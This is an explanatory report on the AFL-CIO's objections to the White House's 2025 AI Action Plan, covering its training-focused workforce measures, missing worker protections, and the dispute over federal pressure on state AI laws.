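# The AFL-CIO's criticism of America's AI Action Plan

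## The plan and what the AFL-CIO said about it

America's AI Action Plan is a strategy that the White House published on July 23, 2025, to speed up the building and use of artificial intelligence (AI) in the United States. The American Federation of Labor and Congress of Industrial Organizations (AFL-CIO), the country's largest federation of labor unions, opposed the plan, saying it was a giveaway to technology companies and would harm workers. The administration had presented the plan as centered on workers. Both sides expect AI to change work a great deal, but they disagree about who should set the terms of that change, and in particular about whether the law should limit how employers use AI to hire, monitor, pay or dismiss people.

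### The Action Plan

President Trump ordered the plan three days after his inauguration. The White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025) gave three advisers 180 days to draft a plan for keeping the United States dominant in AI. They had to coordinate with the White House's economic, domestic-policy and budget officials, and with whichever departments they thought relevant, so the Department of Labor had no guaranteed place in the drafting. The order also began a review of what agencies had done under President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which Trump had revoked. The drafters had more than 10,000 public comments to draw on, according to the House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), a briefing paper for a hearing on the plan.

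*America's AI Action Plan* (White House, 2025) was signed by Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser; David Sacks, the president's special adviser for AI and cryptocurrency; and Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, who signed in his second role as national security adviser. The plan groups more than 90 recommended actions under three "pillars". The innovation pillar covers deregulation, scientific research and the spread of AI through business and government. The infrastructure pillar covers data centers, chip factories and the power grid. The third pillar covers exports, export controls and other matters of diplomacy and security. Two of the plan's 30 topics directly concern the workforce. One is about AI skills and the study of AI's effects on jobs, and the other is about training people to build and run the new infrastructure.

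Although only two of the plan's 30 topics are about workers, Kratsios, Sacks and Rubio put workers first among the principles that cut across all three pillars, and they called their program a "worker-first AI agenda". They argued, roughly, that building data centers creates well-paid jobs, that AI makes workers more productive and creates new industries, which offer people more ways to get ahead, and that discoveries in medicine and manufacturing raise everyone's standard of living. They expected the technology to complement people's work, not replace it. They conceded that AI will alter work in every industry and occupation, and that this calls for "a serious workforce response", by which they meant training and better data. They also said that AI is "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage". If all of this is right, light regulation serves workers as much as companies,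 because rules that slow the technology also delay the jobs. The Department of Labor (2025) promoted the plan in similar terms on the day of its release, with a list of training and apprenticeship measures.

The plan does not itself change the law. CSET, a Georgetown University research center that studies technology and security, pointed out at the time that the plan's main proposals are only proposals and are limited to the tools of the federal government. Federal agencies do have considerable power. They can rewrite their own rules and guidance, choose what they buy and, within limits, attach conditions to the money they hand out, but only Congress can amend the statutes on wages, discrimination or union rights. So the plan took no statutory right away from any worker, and it could not have created one, such as a right to have a human review a dismissal recommended by software. This answers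 only part of the federation's complaint, since the drafters could have asked Congress for such a right or told the Labor Department to issue guidance on the subject.

Trump signed three executive orders on the same day, and these do bind federal agencies. According to the House Science Committee's summary, one requires agencies to buy only those large language models (the systems behind chatbots) that meet standards of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Another sets up a program to promote exports of American chips, models and cloud services. The third eases permitting for data centers and their power supply, and provides for financial support to projects that draw more than 100 megawatts or have $500 million from their main sponsor. None of the three deals with employers' use of AI on their staff. The administration could point to two earlier orders, from April 2025, as its workforce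 policy, one on AI education and the other on training for skilled trades.

### The federation and the fight over state laws

The AFL-CIO is a federation of 63 unions with nearly 15 million members. The unions handle collective bargaining, in which they negotiate binding contracts with employers, while the federation lobbies, campaigns and coordinates. Its president, Liz Shuler, is its main spokesperson on AI. In 2021 she created the AFL-CIO Technology Institute to work with unions, employers, universities and government on new technology. Ed Wytkind was the institute's interim executive director in the autumn of 2025, and Lauren McFerran has since taken over, according to The School Leader's *Voters Demand AI Guardrails and Trust Labor to Lead*. The AFL-CIO's state federations have their own presidents and do much of the lobbying in state capitals. In the summer of 2025 the AFL-CIO formed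 an AI task force of state federations, led by Chrissy Lynch of Massachusetts and Lorena Gonzalez of California, who have tended to use harsher language than Shuler.

When the plan came out, the federation had just won a fight in Congress that touched on the same questions. Republicans had put a state AI moratorium into their budget bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. It would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years, a form of preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law. In June 2025 the AFL-CIO and 29 national labor organizations asked senators to take it out. The signatories listed in the Transportation Trades Department's *Unions Urge Senators to Remove Ban on State-Level AI Accountability Laws* include nurses, teachers, miners, screenwriters, elevator constructors and the union of professional football players. (A later notice, the NYC CLC's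 *Unions Urge Senators to Remove Ban on State-Level AI Accountability Laws*, gives the number as 32, presumably because more unions signed.)

The unions argued that because Congress had passed no meaningful AI regulation, the states were the "last line of defense". All 50 states had introduced measures on AI and about 40 had passed some, under both Republican and Democratic governments. A ban would wipe out existing rules and stop states from writing better ones for a decade. The unions warned of worker surveillance, dismissal by algorithm, automated manipulation of prices and wages, deepfakes, and dangerous experiments with automated systems. Only some of these harms occur at work. The federation was already using "AI safety" to cover consumers and patients as well as employees, and it still does.

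In late June, Senators Marsha Blackburn and Ted Cruz offered a compromise that would cut the ban from ten years to five. The AFL-CIO's director of government affairs, Jody Calemine (2025), wrote to every senator on June 30 that the new version was in one respect worse than the old. As he read it, the compromise would also block the common law, the judge-made rules on matters such as negligence and fraud, wherever enforcing it placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on technology companies. A person harmed by an AI system might then be unable to rely on either a state statute or an ordinary lawsuit. Calemine called this a "big favor to multibillion dollar companies" and urged senators to vote for an amendment by Maria Cantwell and Ed Markey that would remove the provision.

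On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Unions were among many opponents, including Republican governors and attorneys general, so the margin is not a measure of labor's own strength. Three weeks later the administration published a plan whose recommendations included having agencies consider a state's AI rules when awarding federal money. Having just defeated the moratorium, its opponents saw this as the same proposal in another form.

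### What the federation said, and when

No known AFL-CIO statement about the plan dates from the last week of July 2025, but other critics spoke out around the time of its release. Shortly before the release, the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, announced a "People's AI Action Plan" with more than 90 organizations, including labor groups, and charged that "Big Tech interests" had written the White House's version. Two days after the release, Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Plan Ditches Worker Protections, Keeps Training Focus* (2025) cited attorneys who said the plan didn't mention discrimination, pay or other legal problems that AI can cause at work. The AFL-CIO later made similar complaints, so these earlier ones could easily be misattributed to it.

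By mid-August the federation was focusing on the states. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported on August 15 on the new task force and on Gonzalez's sense of urgency now that the moratorium had failed. Robert Atkinson, who heads a Washington think tank on technology policy, dismissed the campaign as "Luddite-inspired" and advised unions to press Congress for better programs for displaced workers. His advice is close to the administration's position that government should help people adjust to the technology without restricting it. Seth Harris, a former acting labor secretary under President Obama, thought it reasonable to limit the risks early, even though nobody yet knew how AI would affect jobs.

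The federation made its first full statement on AI policy on October 15, 2025, when it launched its "Workers First Initiative on AI", a set of principles with a campaign to promote them. In that day's AFL-CIO press release, Shuler rejected "the false choice between American competitiveness on the world stage" and respect for workers' rights, a direct reply to the argument that the United States is in a race and must not slow down. Lynch said Trump and Vice President Vance had given billionaire technology executives "the green light to bulldoze the rights and jobs of working-class families". Gonzalez criticized the companies' "dangerous deregulatory agenda". The federation also accused some members of Congress and the White House of trying to shield the AI industry from liability and oversight.

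However, the release does not mention the Action Plan; journalists made the connection. Axios' *15 million workers vs. Big Tech's AI rush* (2025) contrasted the initiative with the plan's deregulatory stance. The Verge's article of the same day, *Major federation of unions calls for 'worker-centered AI' future*, presented the plan as Trump's revival of the moratorium. That overstates the plan. It pressures states by recommending that funding decisions take their rules into account, whereas the moratorium would have barred states from enforcing their laws.

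The AFL-CIO's sharpest criticism of the plan itself is in an undated email to supporters, where it wrote that the administration had released an AI Action Plan "that amounts to a massive giveaway to Big Tech" and that "would harm workers and make us all unsafe". The email advertises the Workers First Initiative, so it dates from the initiative's October launch or later, though some readers have taken it for an immediate reaction because it places the plan "earlier this summer". The School Leader's *AFL-CIO Launches "Workers First Initiative on AI"*, an account of the launch on a union news site for school administrators, quotes the same line. The federation did not cite any page or provision of the plan. By "giveaway" it probably meant, in large part, the pressure on state laws, because in the sentence just before, it complained that the administration was failing to listen to voters and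 to state lawmakers of both parties.

Shuler's 2026 statements were more about the administration's general approach than the plan. At an event in Sacramento with the heads of several state federations, she called on states to protect workers from AI and asked employers and officials to "bring us to the table now, not after the fact". The Maritime Trades Department's *Federation* reprinted the quote on February 5. In April she appeared at a press conference with Senator Bernie Sanders and Shawn Fain, the president of the United Auto Workers. According to Axios' *Unions bash AI as opposition grows* (2026), she described a race to advance AI at all costs, with "no guardrails or protections for people", as "reckless and dangerous". In June she told Semafor's Eleanor Mueller that the federation was concentrating on state legislatures because she saw little movement in Washington with "the tech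 bros in charge".

The union complaints in Bloomberg Government's *Trump's AI Plan Leaves Labor Groups Wanting More Tech Guardrails*, from April 2026, were a response to the administration's AI framework of March 2026, which is a separate document from the Action Plan. People sometimes read them as part of this series.

### Three charges

Out of these statements come three charges against the Action Plan, and the federation made them with very different degrees of directness.

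The only charge the AFL-CIO stated outright was that the plan favors technology companies, which it made with the phrase "massive giveaway to Big Tech." Calemine had used much the same language about the moratorium before the plan existed.

The AFL-CIO only partly stated the criticism that the plan offers training but no worker protections. It said explicitly that the plan would harm workers but did not explain how. The reason has to be inferred from the rest of the email, which complained that companies were bringing in AI "without guardrails in place to protect workers from harm", and from the federation's defense of state laws in June. The protections it has in mind are enforceable limits on practices such as surveillance or automated dismissal. The explicit contrast between training and protections came from the attorneys in July. The AFL-CIO includes training in its own October principles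 but objects to making it the whole policy.

The third charge, that the plan gives workers no voice in how AI is designed, bought and used, is inferred from the AFL-CIO's positions elsewhere. The federation does not make this complaint about the plan specifically in any of its dated statements. Its *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the text of the October principles, calls for worker input from the research stage onward and for protections negotiated through collective bargaining. Wytkind told The Verge that the law could require companies to involve workers in the future of new technologies. The federation would therefore have reason to object to a national strategy without such a requirement.

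## Job training and missing worker protections

The AFL-CIO wants the government to help workers adapt to AI and to limit what employers may do with it. Helping workers adapt can mean teaching them to use AI or retraining them if they lose their jobs to it. All twelve of the Action Plan's workforce recommendations are about helping workers adapt or studying how they fare.

### The plan's workforce measures

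Six of the twelve recommendations are in the plan's innovation pillar, under "Empower American Workers in the Age of AI". The other six are in the infrastructure pillar, under "Train a Skilled Workforce for AI Infrastructure", and mainly address shortages of electricians, heating and cooling technicians and workers in similar trades. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), a copy in an online archive of AI policy, reproduces both parts in full. None of the twelve specifies an amount of funding or a deadline.

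| Measure | Agencies | Action | Source of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI literacy and skills | Labor, Education, Commerce, National Science Foundation (NSF) | Make AI skills a core aim of education and job-training programs | Existing programs |
| Tax guidance | Treasury | Clarify that employers can often pay for AI training tax-free | Tax relief, no estimate |
| Labor-market data | Bureau of Labor Statistics, Census Bureau, Bureau of Economic Analysis | Use existing data to study AI adoption, jobs gained and lost, and wages | None named |
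| AI Workforce Research Hub | Labor, with the three statistical agencies | Publish regular analyses and plan for different levels of impact | None named |
| Rapid retraining | Labor | Retrain people who lose jobs to AI; advise states on helping those at risk | "Available discretionary funding, where appropriate" |
| Pilot projects | Labor, Commerce | Have states and workforce organizations test new approaches | Existing legal authorities |
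| Priority occupations | Labor, Commerce | Identify key infrastructure jobs and write voluntary skills frameworks | None named |
| Industry-driven training | Labor, Energy, Education, Commerce, NSF | Support courses that employers help design | Priority for programs that meet employers' demand |
| Early exposure | Labor, Education, NSF | Introduce school students to infrastructure jobs | None named |
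| Vocational courses | Education | Advise states on updating curricula | None named |
| Registered apprenticeships | Labor | Expand them in infrastructure jobs and simplify registration | None named |
| Research training | Energy | Offer more hands-on training through national laboratories | None named |

The plan omits funding amounts partly because only Congress can appropriate money. But its wording on retraining is weak enough that the Labor Department could comply while spending very little.

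The same recommendation includes what may be the plan's most useful idea for workers, which is to train them before they lose their jobs. States have federal Rapid Response funds that normally pay for help once an employer has announced a layoff. The plan calls for the department to explain how states can use these funds earlier, to train people who are still employed. The tax guidance is narrower because it would help only workers whose employers choose to pay for training.

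The infrastructure part of America's AI Action Plan gives employers the lead in job training. They are to design courses with training organizations, and funding priority goes to programs that produce the workers employers are looking for. This makes some sense, because a course is of little use to trainees if nobody will hire them afterward. But the plan sets no conditions on how employers must pay or treat the people they hire.

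### What the plan leaves out

Seyfarth's *Trump Administration Releases AI Action Plan and Three Executive Orders on AI* (2025), a law firm's briefing for employers, noted that the plan does not discuss disparate impact, selection procedures or other uses of AI in employment. Legally, a practice has a disparate impact when it looks neutral but disproportionately harms a protected group. An example is a hiring test that screens out far more women than men and has no good business reason.

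The plan comes closest to addressing workplace discrimination in its instructions to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST is to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework, a leading guide to managing the risks of AI. The Seyfarth lawyers thought this wouldn't change employers' legal duties, because the framework is voluntary. The drafters also suggested that regulators explore using tests of AI systems when they apply existing law. An agency could use such tests to check hiring software for bias, but the plan doesn't mention this.

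The attorneys who spoke to Bloomberg Government in July 2025 also complained that the plan left out pay. The plan mentions wages as a subject for statisticians to study and as an attraction of the skilled trades, but it does not address software that sets or cuts workers' pay. It mentions surveillance in connection with Chinese companies' influence on international standards, not with employers. It makes no recommendations on automated dismissal, notice of layoffs or collective bargaining.

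Existing employment law still applied. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main federal law against job discrimination, covers an employer's decisions whether or not they are made with software. Congress wrote disparate-impact liability into it in 1991. In April 2025 Trump told federal agencies to deprioritize disparate-impact cases, but Seyfarth's lawyers pointed out that workers can still sue on this ground. They may, however, have to do so without the government's help.

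Other federal laws cover minimum wages and overtime, workplace safety, disability, and the right to organize and bargain. The Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act requires employers with 100 or more workers to give 60 days' notice of a plant closing or mass layoff. Congress wrote these laws before employers had modern AI, and they are poorly suited to harms from constant measurement or unexplained scores.

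President Biden's Labor Department had tried to address this with eight principles on AI for developers and employers, published in May 2024, and a longer guide to good practice that October. It urged employers to tell workers when and how they used AI, keep meaningful human oversight of important employment decisions, limit the data they collected, and retrain or redeploy people whose jobs AI displaced. It also urged them to give workers and their unions a real part in designing and using the systems. The principles were voluntary, so workers lost no enforceable rights when the administration changed, though they did lose an official standard they could cite to their employers.

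The department's changes to binding rules and enforcement may matter more. *Trump's Labor nominee touts experience and fraud prevention as he seeks confirmation* (Freking, 2026) describes Keith Sonderling's July 2026 confirmation hearing for labor secretary, where Senator Patty Murray objected that the department had rescinded a Biden-era rule extending overtime pay to an estimated 4 million people. (A federal judge had already blocked the rule.) She also said that the department had fired most of the staff who protect workers from discrimination by federal contractors, and that it was preparing a rule that would let companies classify more workers as independent contractors. Federal wage law covers only employees, so a driver or courier directed by an app could lose its protection entirely. None of these changes comes from the Action Plan, but they weaken the argument that existing law will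 cover what the plan omits.

### An example from a warehouse

For example, a worker in a large non-union warehouse carries a handheld scanner that records how fast she picks items, and software uses that record to score her. Under the plan, she might get a course in AI skills, and the Hub might later count her employer among the companies that use AI. But she would have no right to see her score or learn how the software calculates it.

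Federal law gives her no general right of this sort either. It does require her employer to pay for all the time she works and to keep the workplace safe, which matters if the pace is injuring people. It also bars the employer from punishing her and her coworkers for complaining together about the scoring. A few states go further. Since 2022, California has required large warehouses to give workers a written description of their quotas and has forbidden quotas that prevent them from taking meal or rest breaks.

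Then her score drops and she receives an automated warning. The plan offers her no help at this point. Most American workers are employed at will, so an employer may discipline or dismiss them for any reason the law does not specifically forbid, including a score that is simply wrong. If her score fell because of a disability or a pregnancy, she may be entitled to have her work adjusted. If the software marks women or older workers down much more than others, she may have a discrimination claim, but her employer and the software's vendor hold the data she needs to prove it. A union contract would probably help her most, because these contracts usually require just cause for discipline and let workers challenge it.

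Finally the company installs robots and lets her go. The plan does offer some help at this stage. Her state could have used Rapid Response funds to train her before the layoff. Afterward she might get retraining as a displaced worker, or an apprenticeship as an electrician if someone is building a data center nearby. Unemployment insurance may support her in the meantime. If she is part of a mass layoff, the WARN Act entitles her to 60 days' notice, but a company that replaces its workers a few at a time can avoid having to give it.

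If the company dismisses her for her low score a month before the robots arrive, officials may not count her as displaced by AI, and she could miss out on the retraining.

### The case for training and data first

The Department of Labor said workers would be "central" to the administration's AI policy. David Sacks said "we must center American workers and avoid Orwellian uses of AI", according to Government Technology. "Orwellian uses" could describe software that monitors people at work, but the plan sets no limits on such software.

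Sonderling, then deputy secretary, made the case in more detail in *The Trump Administration's AI Action Plan is bringing agility to America's workforce*. He argued that the greatest challenge would probably be the speed of change, not the loss of jobs. Nobody can be sure how AI's capabilities will develop, he wrote, so the government needs a training system that can react quickly and a steady supply of data to guide it. If he is right, rules written now could target the wrong problems, while skills and data would be useful in almost any future.

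Evidence on jobs gives him some support. Fain (2026), in *No-Regrets Bets*, reported on research by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford on workers aged 22 to 25. In the occupations most exposed to AI, employment of this group was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of young workers in less exposed occupations. The gap had been 13% a year earlier. The researchers could not establish that AI was the cause.

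At a Senate hearing in July 2026, the economist Liya Palagashvili said the pattern looked more like slower hiring than layoffs, and that some of it may have begun before the major generative AI models came out. Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI's workforce impacts* (2026) also quoted Justin Heck of Opportunity@Work, a group that promotes skills-based hiring. He warned that a company that automates the demanding parts of its jobs may destroy its own path for developing future managers.

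Uncertainty about the number of jobs is a good reason to collect data before planning for mass unemployment, but a much weaker reason to delay rules on scoring and dismissal. Employers already use software for both, and workers have reason to want to know why they were disciplined, whatever the national forecast. Even on displacement, *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* (2026), from the Washington Center for Equitable Growth, a think tank, argues that uncertainty about the pace of job losses is "no excuse" for failing to help workers today.

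Much also depends on whether retraining works. The research company Mathematica tested this for the Labor Department in a randomized trial of the programs that preceded today's federal job-training system. Between 2011 and 2013, researchers randomly assigned more than 34,000 job seekers in 28 randomly chosen local areas to one of three levels of service. Some got only basic help, such as job listings. Others also got one-to-one help from staff, and the rest got all of this plus access to money for training. Over the next 30 months, the one-to-one help raised people's earnings, but adding access to training money did not raise them further.

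This suggests that offering displaced workers money for courses, which is roughly what the plan means by rapid retraining, will not do much by itself to raise their earnings. It doesn't prove that training is useless, because many people without access to the program's money found training elsewhere, and 30 months may be too short for a long course to raise earnings. Programs that screen applicants and train them for particular industries, in close contact with employers, have done better in other randomized trials. The plan's infrastructure part is closer to that model, though its main purpose is to fill shortages in the skilled trades rather than to help people displaced by AI.

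### What the Labor Department has delivered

The Department of Labor has mostly produced guidance and websites. In February 2026, it published an AI literacy framework for employers, educators and state agencies. The framework sets no new rules, according to *Labor Agency Pushes Employers to Better Train Workers on AI Use* (Bloomberg Law, 2026). In April, the department opened an online portal that helps organizations add AI skills to registered apprenticeships.

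The largest sum tied to the plan's workforce goals comes from the NSF, not the Department of Labor. The NSF is offering up to $224 million for as many as 56 state and territory centers that will help workers and businesses prepare for AI, an average of $4 million each if it funds them all. Under an April 2026 agreement, the department will connect these centers to its job centers and apprenticeship programs.

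Sonderling said in August that the country had 530,000 active registered apprentices, about half of Trump's goal, according to Axios' *Labor Department taps tech giants for AI jobs data* (2026). The number covers apprentices in every trade, so it does not measure how many got their places because of the Action Plan.

The Hub did not open in January 2026, as Sonderling had promised. In late April the department's chief innovation officer, Taylor Stockton, said only that it would open in "the coming months", as FedScoop reported in *Labor Department nears launch of AI workforce hub* (2026). Stockton wanted it to become "the central source of truth for how AI is impacting work", combining government statistics with company data that the public had never seen. The department's web page for the project, now called the AI Workforce Hub, still described it in the future tense after Sonderling became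 acting secretary in April. In August Sonderling told Axios that OpenAI, Google, Meta and Amazon were among the companies sharing data, and that the department would publish the findings. It is unclear whether the Hub has opened since then.

The Department of Labor's *AI workforce hub* page lists 41 founding partners. They include AI developers, large employers such as Walmart and PepsiCo, recruitment firms, and companies such as Workday and UKG that sell software for managing staff. No union is on the list, although Stockton called unions a "really important stakeholder".

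Such partners can quickly supply information about job openings and skills, but they are less likely to volunteer evidence that their own products or practices treat workers badly. The Conference Board, a business research group, warned in a May 2026 briefing, *The Department of Labor and AI Data Sharing*, of selection bias if the participating companies are untypical or if those with sensitive effects on their workforce decline to share data. It added that even with good data, it will be hard to tell whether AI caused a layoff or was just one part of a reorganization.

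Some in Congress want more than voluntary data. A bill from Republican Jim Banks, which Democrat John Hickenlooper and others support, would require the department to set up the Hub. According to Roll Call, it would also make employers disclose whether AI was a factor in a mass layoff. The bill's text, published as the U.S. Senate's *AI Workforce PREPARE Act*, would do this by amending the WARN Act. The warehouse worker would then learn whether AI contributed to her layoff, if the layoff was large enough for the law to apply.

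In June 2026 California launched its own tracker of AI-related job losses without waiting for the federal government (Moon, *California launches tracker for AI-related job losses*, 2026). In December a task force of two of the Hub's founding partners, the chipmaker Nvidia and the Special Competitive Studies Project, published 19 recommendations on AI and work. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. AI Task Force Urges Action*, they include better labor data and more support for workers. The task force wants government, industry, labor and others to design or implement the recommendations, ideally within 12 to 24 months.

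## Deregulation, state laws and the charge of favoring technology companies

The AFL-CIO never explained why it called the plan a giveaway, but it probably meant that the plan removes rules on AI companies without replacing them, so the companies gain while workers lose protection. The plan does offer no new worker protections, since its workforce measures are about training and data. Whether it removes rules that protect workers is harder to say, and the answer differs for federal and state rules.

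### Federal rules

The plan's section on red tape, which AGORA reproduces, first calls for a search for rules to remove. The White House science office was to ask businesses and the public which federal regulations hold AI back, which it did in September 2025. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees agencies' spending and rulemaking, was to work with every agency to revise or repeal whatever "unnecessarily" hinders AI "development or deployment". Deployment includes an employer's use of AI, so rules on how companies select or monitor their staff could be among those revised or repealed. The search also covers guidance and policy statements, which an agency can usually withdraw at once. To repeal a binding regulation, however, an agency generally has to take public comments and give reasons that will hold up in court.

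America's AI Action Plan did not name any labor rule for repeal. There were few to name, because the federal government had written hardly any binding rules on AI at work and Biden's principles for employers were voluntary. The aims of the plan's search for rules to repeal clearly favor companies, but it's hard to point to a federal protection that workers lost because of it.

The plan also called for a review of cases at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices. The review was meant to ensure that investigations begun under Biden did not rest on legal theories that "unduly burden AI innovation". The government was also to seek changes to past orders and settlements that imposed such a burden. The law firm Goodwin (2025) called the plan's deregulatory measures extraordinary and noted that Congress had created the FTC as an independent agency.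 The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) objected that the review could put business interests ahead of consumer protection. It called the plan "yet another gift to Big Tech", months before the AFL-CIO used similar words.

In December 2025 the FTC cited the plan when it set aside a 2024 order against Rytr, a company whose AI tool could write fake customer reviews. The decision benefited an AI company, but the order had protected shoppers rather than workers. The FTC does sometimes protect workers. In 2021 Amazon paid $61.7 million to settle FTC charges that it had kept tips meant for its delivery drivers. A commission wary of new theories of liability may bring fewer cases about pay set by software, but it can still challenge withheld tips under existing theories.

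### State rules and federal money

States have gone further than Washington in regulating AI at work, so the plan's advice about them matters more to employees. The plan recommends that the Office of Management and Budget make sure agencies with discretionary money for AI consider a state's "AI regulatory climate" and limit funding where the state's rules might make the money less effective. It also recommends that the Federal Communications Commission check whether state AI rules interfere with its duties under the Communications Act, which covers telephone, broadcasting and related services and has little bearing on hiring or dismissal.

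A funding condition is weaker than preemption. If Congress preempts a state law, courts will no longer enforce it. A funding condition leaves the law in force, so workers can still rely on it, but the state's legislators have to decide whether to keep it at the risk of losing federal money. Such pressure can work very well. In 1984 Congress threatened to withhold part of the highway funds of any state with a drinking age below 21, and within four years every state had complied. But Congress wrote that condition itself, and an agency can generally impose only conditions allowed by the law that provides the money. The Supreme Court also requires conditions on grants to states to be clear, related to the program's purpose and not coercive. The plan allows for these limits with the phrase "consistent with applicable law".

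America's AI Action Plan also says that the federal government should leave states free to adopt "prudent laws" that do not hold back innovation too much. It gives no example of a prudent law, and the only test it suggests is the effect on innovation. A state law could fail that test even if it greatly benefited workers.

Two of the exposed laws covered AI at work. Colorado passed a law in 2024 that required companies to tell people when they used AI for important decisions about them, including decisions about jobs. It had still not taken effect in March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Irks State Lawmakers Fearing Weaker Rules* (2026). An Illinois law, also passed in 2024, took effect in January 2026. It forbids employers to use AI that discriminates in hiring, promotion, discipline or dismissal, even unintentionally, and requires them to tell workers that they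 are using it. A warehouse worker in Illinois who loses her job over a software score should therefore know that AI was involved, and she can take a discrimination complaint to the state if federal agencies have lost interest in such cases.

Laws like these restrict employers of every kind, including hospitals, banks and shops that buy AI from other companies. If a state gave up these laws to keep its federal money, employers in general would benefit, and technology companies would benefit mainly as employers and as sellers of the software. New York and California also passed safety laws in 2025 that bind AI developers directly, but these protect workers mostly as members of the public. So "giveaway to Big Tech" poorly describes what workers stood to lose, which was protection from their own employers.

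### What business liked about the plan

The day after the plan's release, the White House published about 50 endorsements in *Wide Acclaim for President Trump's Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025). The US Chamber of Commerce, the largest business lobby, praised the plan for "fixing a regulatory landscape hobbled by conflicting state-level laws" and welcomed faster permits and reliable energy. Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, called it a bold step toward "the right regulatory environment for companies like ours to invest in America".

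Workday, which sells software for managing staff, liked the plan's effort to avoid "excessive regulatory hurdles" and its proposals for retraining and more AI in government. The company has a direct interest in how the law treats hiring software because job applicants over 40 have sued it, alleging that its screening tools discriminated against them. Workday denies this. The plan would not change the federal age-discrimination law the applicants rely on.

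Other groups emphasized deregulation less. The Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives, supported the work on infrastructure, permits and training, as well as "clear frameworks" for business. TechNet, a lobbying group for technology companies, also welcomed the removal of regulatory barriers, but it was especially grateful for the administration's willingness to develop best practices with industry.

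The Society for Human Resource Management (SHRM), the main professional association for personnel managers, praised the plan's "worker-first approach". But its full statement also said that concerns about job displacement "are valid and must be addressed", which the White House left out. SHRM recommended solutions that involve "those closest to labor market shifts", meaning employers and personnel departments.

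Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models and one of the companies on the White House's list, noted that many of the plan's recommendations matched its own submission to the government. It welcomed the measures on infrastructure, federal use of AI and safety testing, but wanted strong export controls and attention to catastrophic risks. In a longer statement, it opposed stopping states from protecting their citizens if the federal government failed to act, a position closer to the AFL-CIO's than to the Chamber of Commerce's.

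No labor union appears on the list. The closest is the Oil and Gas Workers Association, which is not an AFL-CIO affiliate. It thanked Trump for the data-center order because more data centers mean more drilling for gas. The White House chose whom to quote, so the absence of unions doesn't prove that all of them opposed the plan. But it had good reason to quote a union's praise in support of a "worker-first" agenda, and it apparently had none to quote.

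The endorsements are good evidence that companies expected to gain. Several, including Anthropic, said the plan reflected what they had asked for. But some of those gains could also help workers. If Meta gets a permit sooner, electricians may get work sooner. The interests of employers and workers conflict more directly over a rule like the one in Illinois, because when an employer is spared the trouble of giving notice, its workers don't get notice. The White House's list doesn't show how much of the expected gain would come at workers' expense, because most of the companies praised many things at once.

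### Growth, China and conflicting rules

The administration replies that workers do better in an economy that builds and uses AI quickly. Companies made the same argument, including the chipmaker Micron, which said in its endorsement that it was investing $200 billion in manufacturing and research to create 90,000 American jobs. Such forecasts come from companies with an interest in the policy, but the investment in data centers and chip factories is real, and so is the demand for workers to build them. It is less clear how much of this investment depends on relaxing rules about hiring or dismissal, since a notice to job applicants in Illinois doesn't affect the land, power and permits that a data center needs.

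The administration's second argument is competition with China. When Trump signed an order against state AI laws in December 2025, he said "there's only going to be one winner" in the race for AI, according to the Associated Press's *Trump signs executive order to block state AI regulations* (2025). The argument is stronger against burdens on the companies that develop AI than against limits on how a supermarket uses it to schedule cashiers.

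America's AI Action Plan describes slow adoption, especially in large, established organizations, as the main obstacle to benefiting from AI, and calls for a "try-first" culture in American industry. If so, each rule for employers gives a cautious company another reason to wait. But the plan attributes slow adoption partly to distrust and a lack of clear standards for managing risk, which are also reasons to adopt rules. Employees who know they can challenge a bad score may be more willing to work with the system that produces it.

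Business groups complain most about conflicting state rules. *A Closer Look at the President's Latest Executive Order* (2025), from Workplace Privacy Report, a law blog for employers, summarized the administration's view that a patchwork of laws is especially hard on startups and on organizations that operate in several states. Texas, for example, forbids using AI with intent to discriminate, while Illinois also forbids unintended discrimination. An employer in both states has to learn both rules, and a small one may have to pay a lawyer to explain them. But an employer that complies with the Illinois law will usually comply with the Texas law too, so the two laws differ but don't contradict each other.

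American employers already deal with many differences among state laws. States can, for instance, set a minimum wage higher than the federal one. In other fields Congress has preferred uniformity. Its 1974 law on private pensions and benefits overrides most state rules on the subject, but it also gave workers substantial federal rights. Either approach could work for AI. The complaint about a patchwork is a good argument for a single national standard, but that standard could be strict or lenient, and the administration wanted a "minimally burdensome" one.

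*How a ban on enforcing state AI regulation harms worker power*, a fact sheet from the labor-aligned Economic Policy Institute, argued that lessons from state laws could inform federal law later. This is a reasonable hope while nobody knows which rules work, although companies bear some of the cost of trying different rules.

### The dispute over state laws since the plan

Four months after the plan, supporters of preemption tried to attach it to the annual defense bill. The AFL-CIO (2025) wrote to House members on November 20 to oppose this. Shuler called it "outrageous" that technology companies were reviving the idea only months after the Senate's 99-to-1 vote. She repeated the unions' earlier argument that states must be free to act while Washington does not. She also cited a Gallup poll in which 80% of adults wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security, even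 if this slowed development. The poll is good evidence that the public wants rules, but it did not cover whether Washington or the states should write them. Congress left preemption out of the bill.

Within five months of the plan, Trump acted without Congress and took its advice on states much further. Executive Order 14365, signed on December 11, told the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the commerce secretary to publish an evaluation of state laws that conflict with federal policy, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *Executive Order to challenge or deter state laws*. The plan had asked agencies to consider a state's AI rules when they awarded money, but the order made some broadband funding depend on whether a state would pause enforcement of the AI laws in question, according to Seyfarth. The order singled out Colorado's law, which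 would have protected job applicants, on the ground that its ban on "algorithmic discrimination" might force AI models to produce false results.

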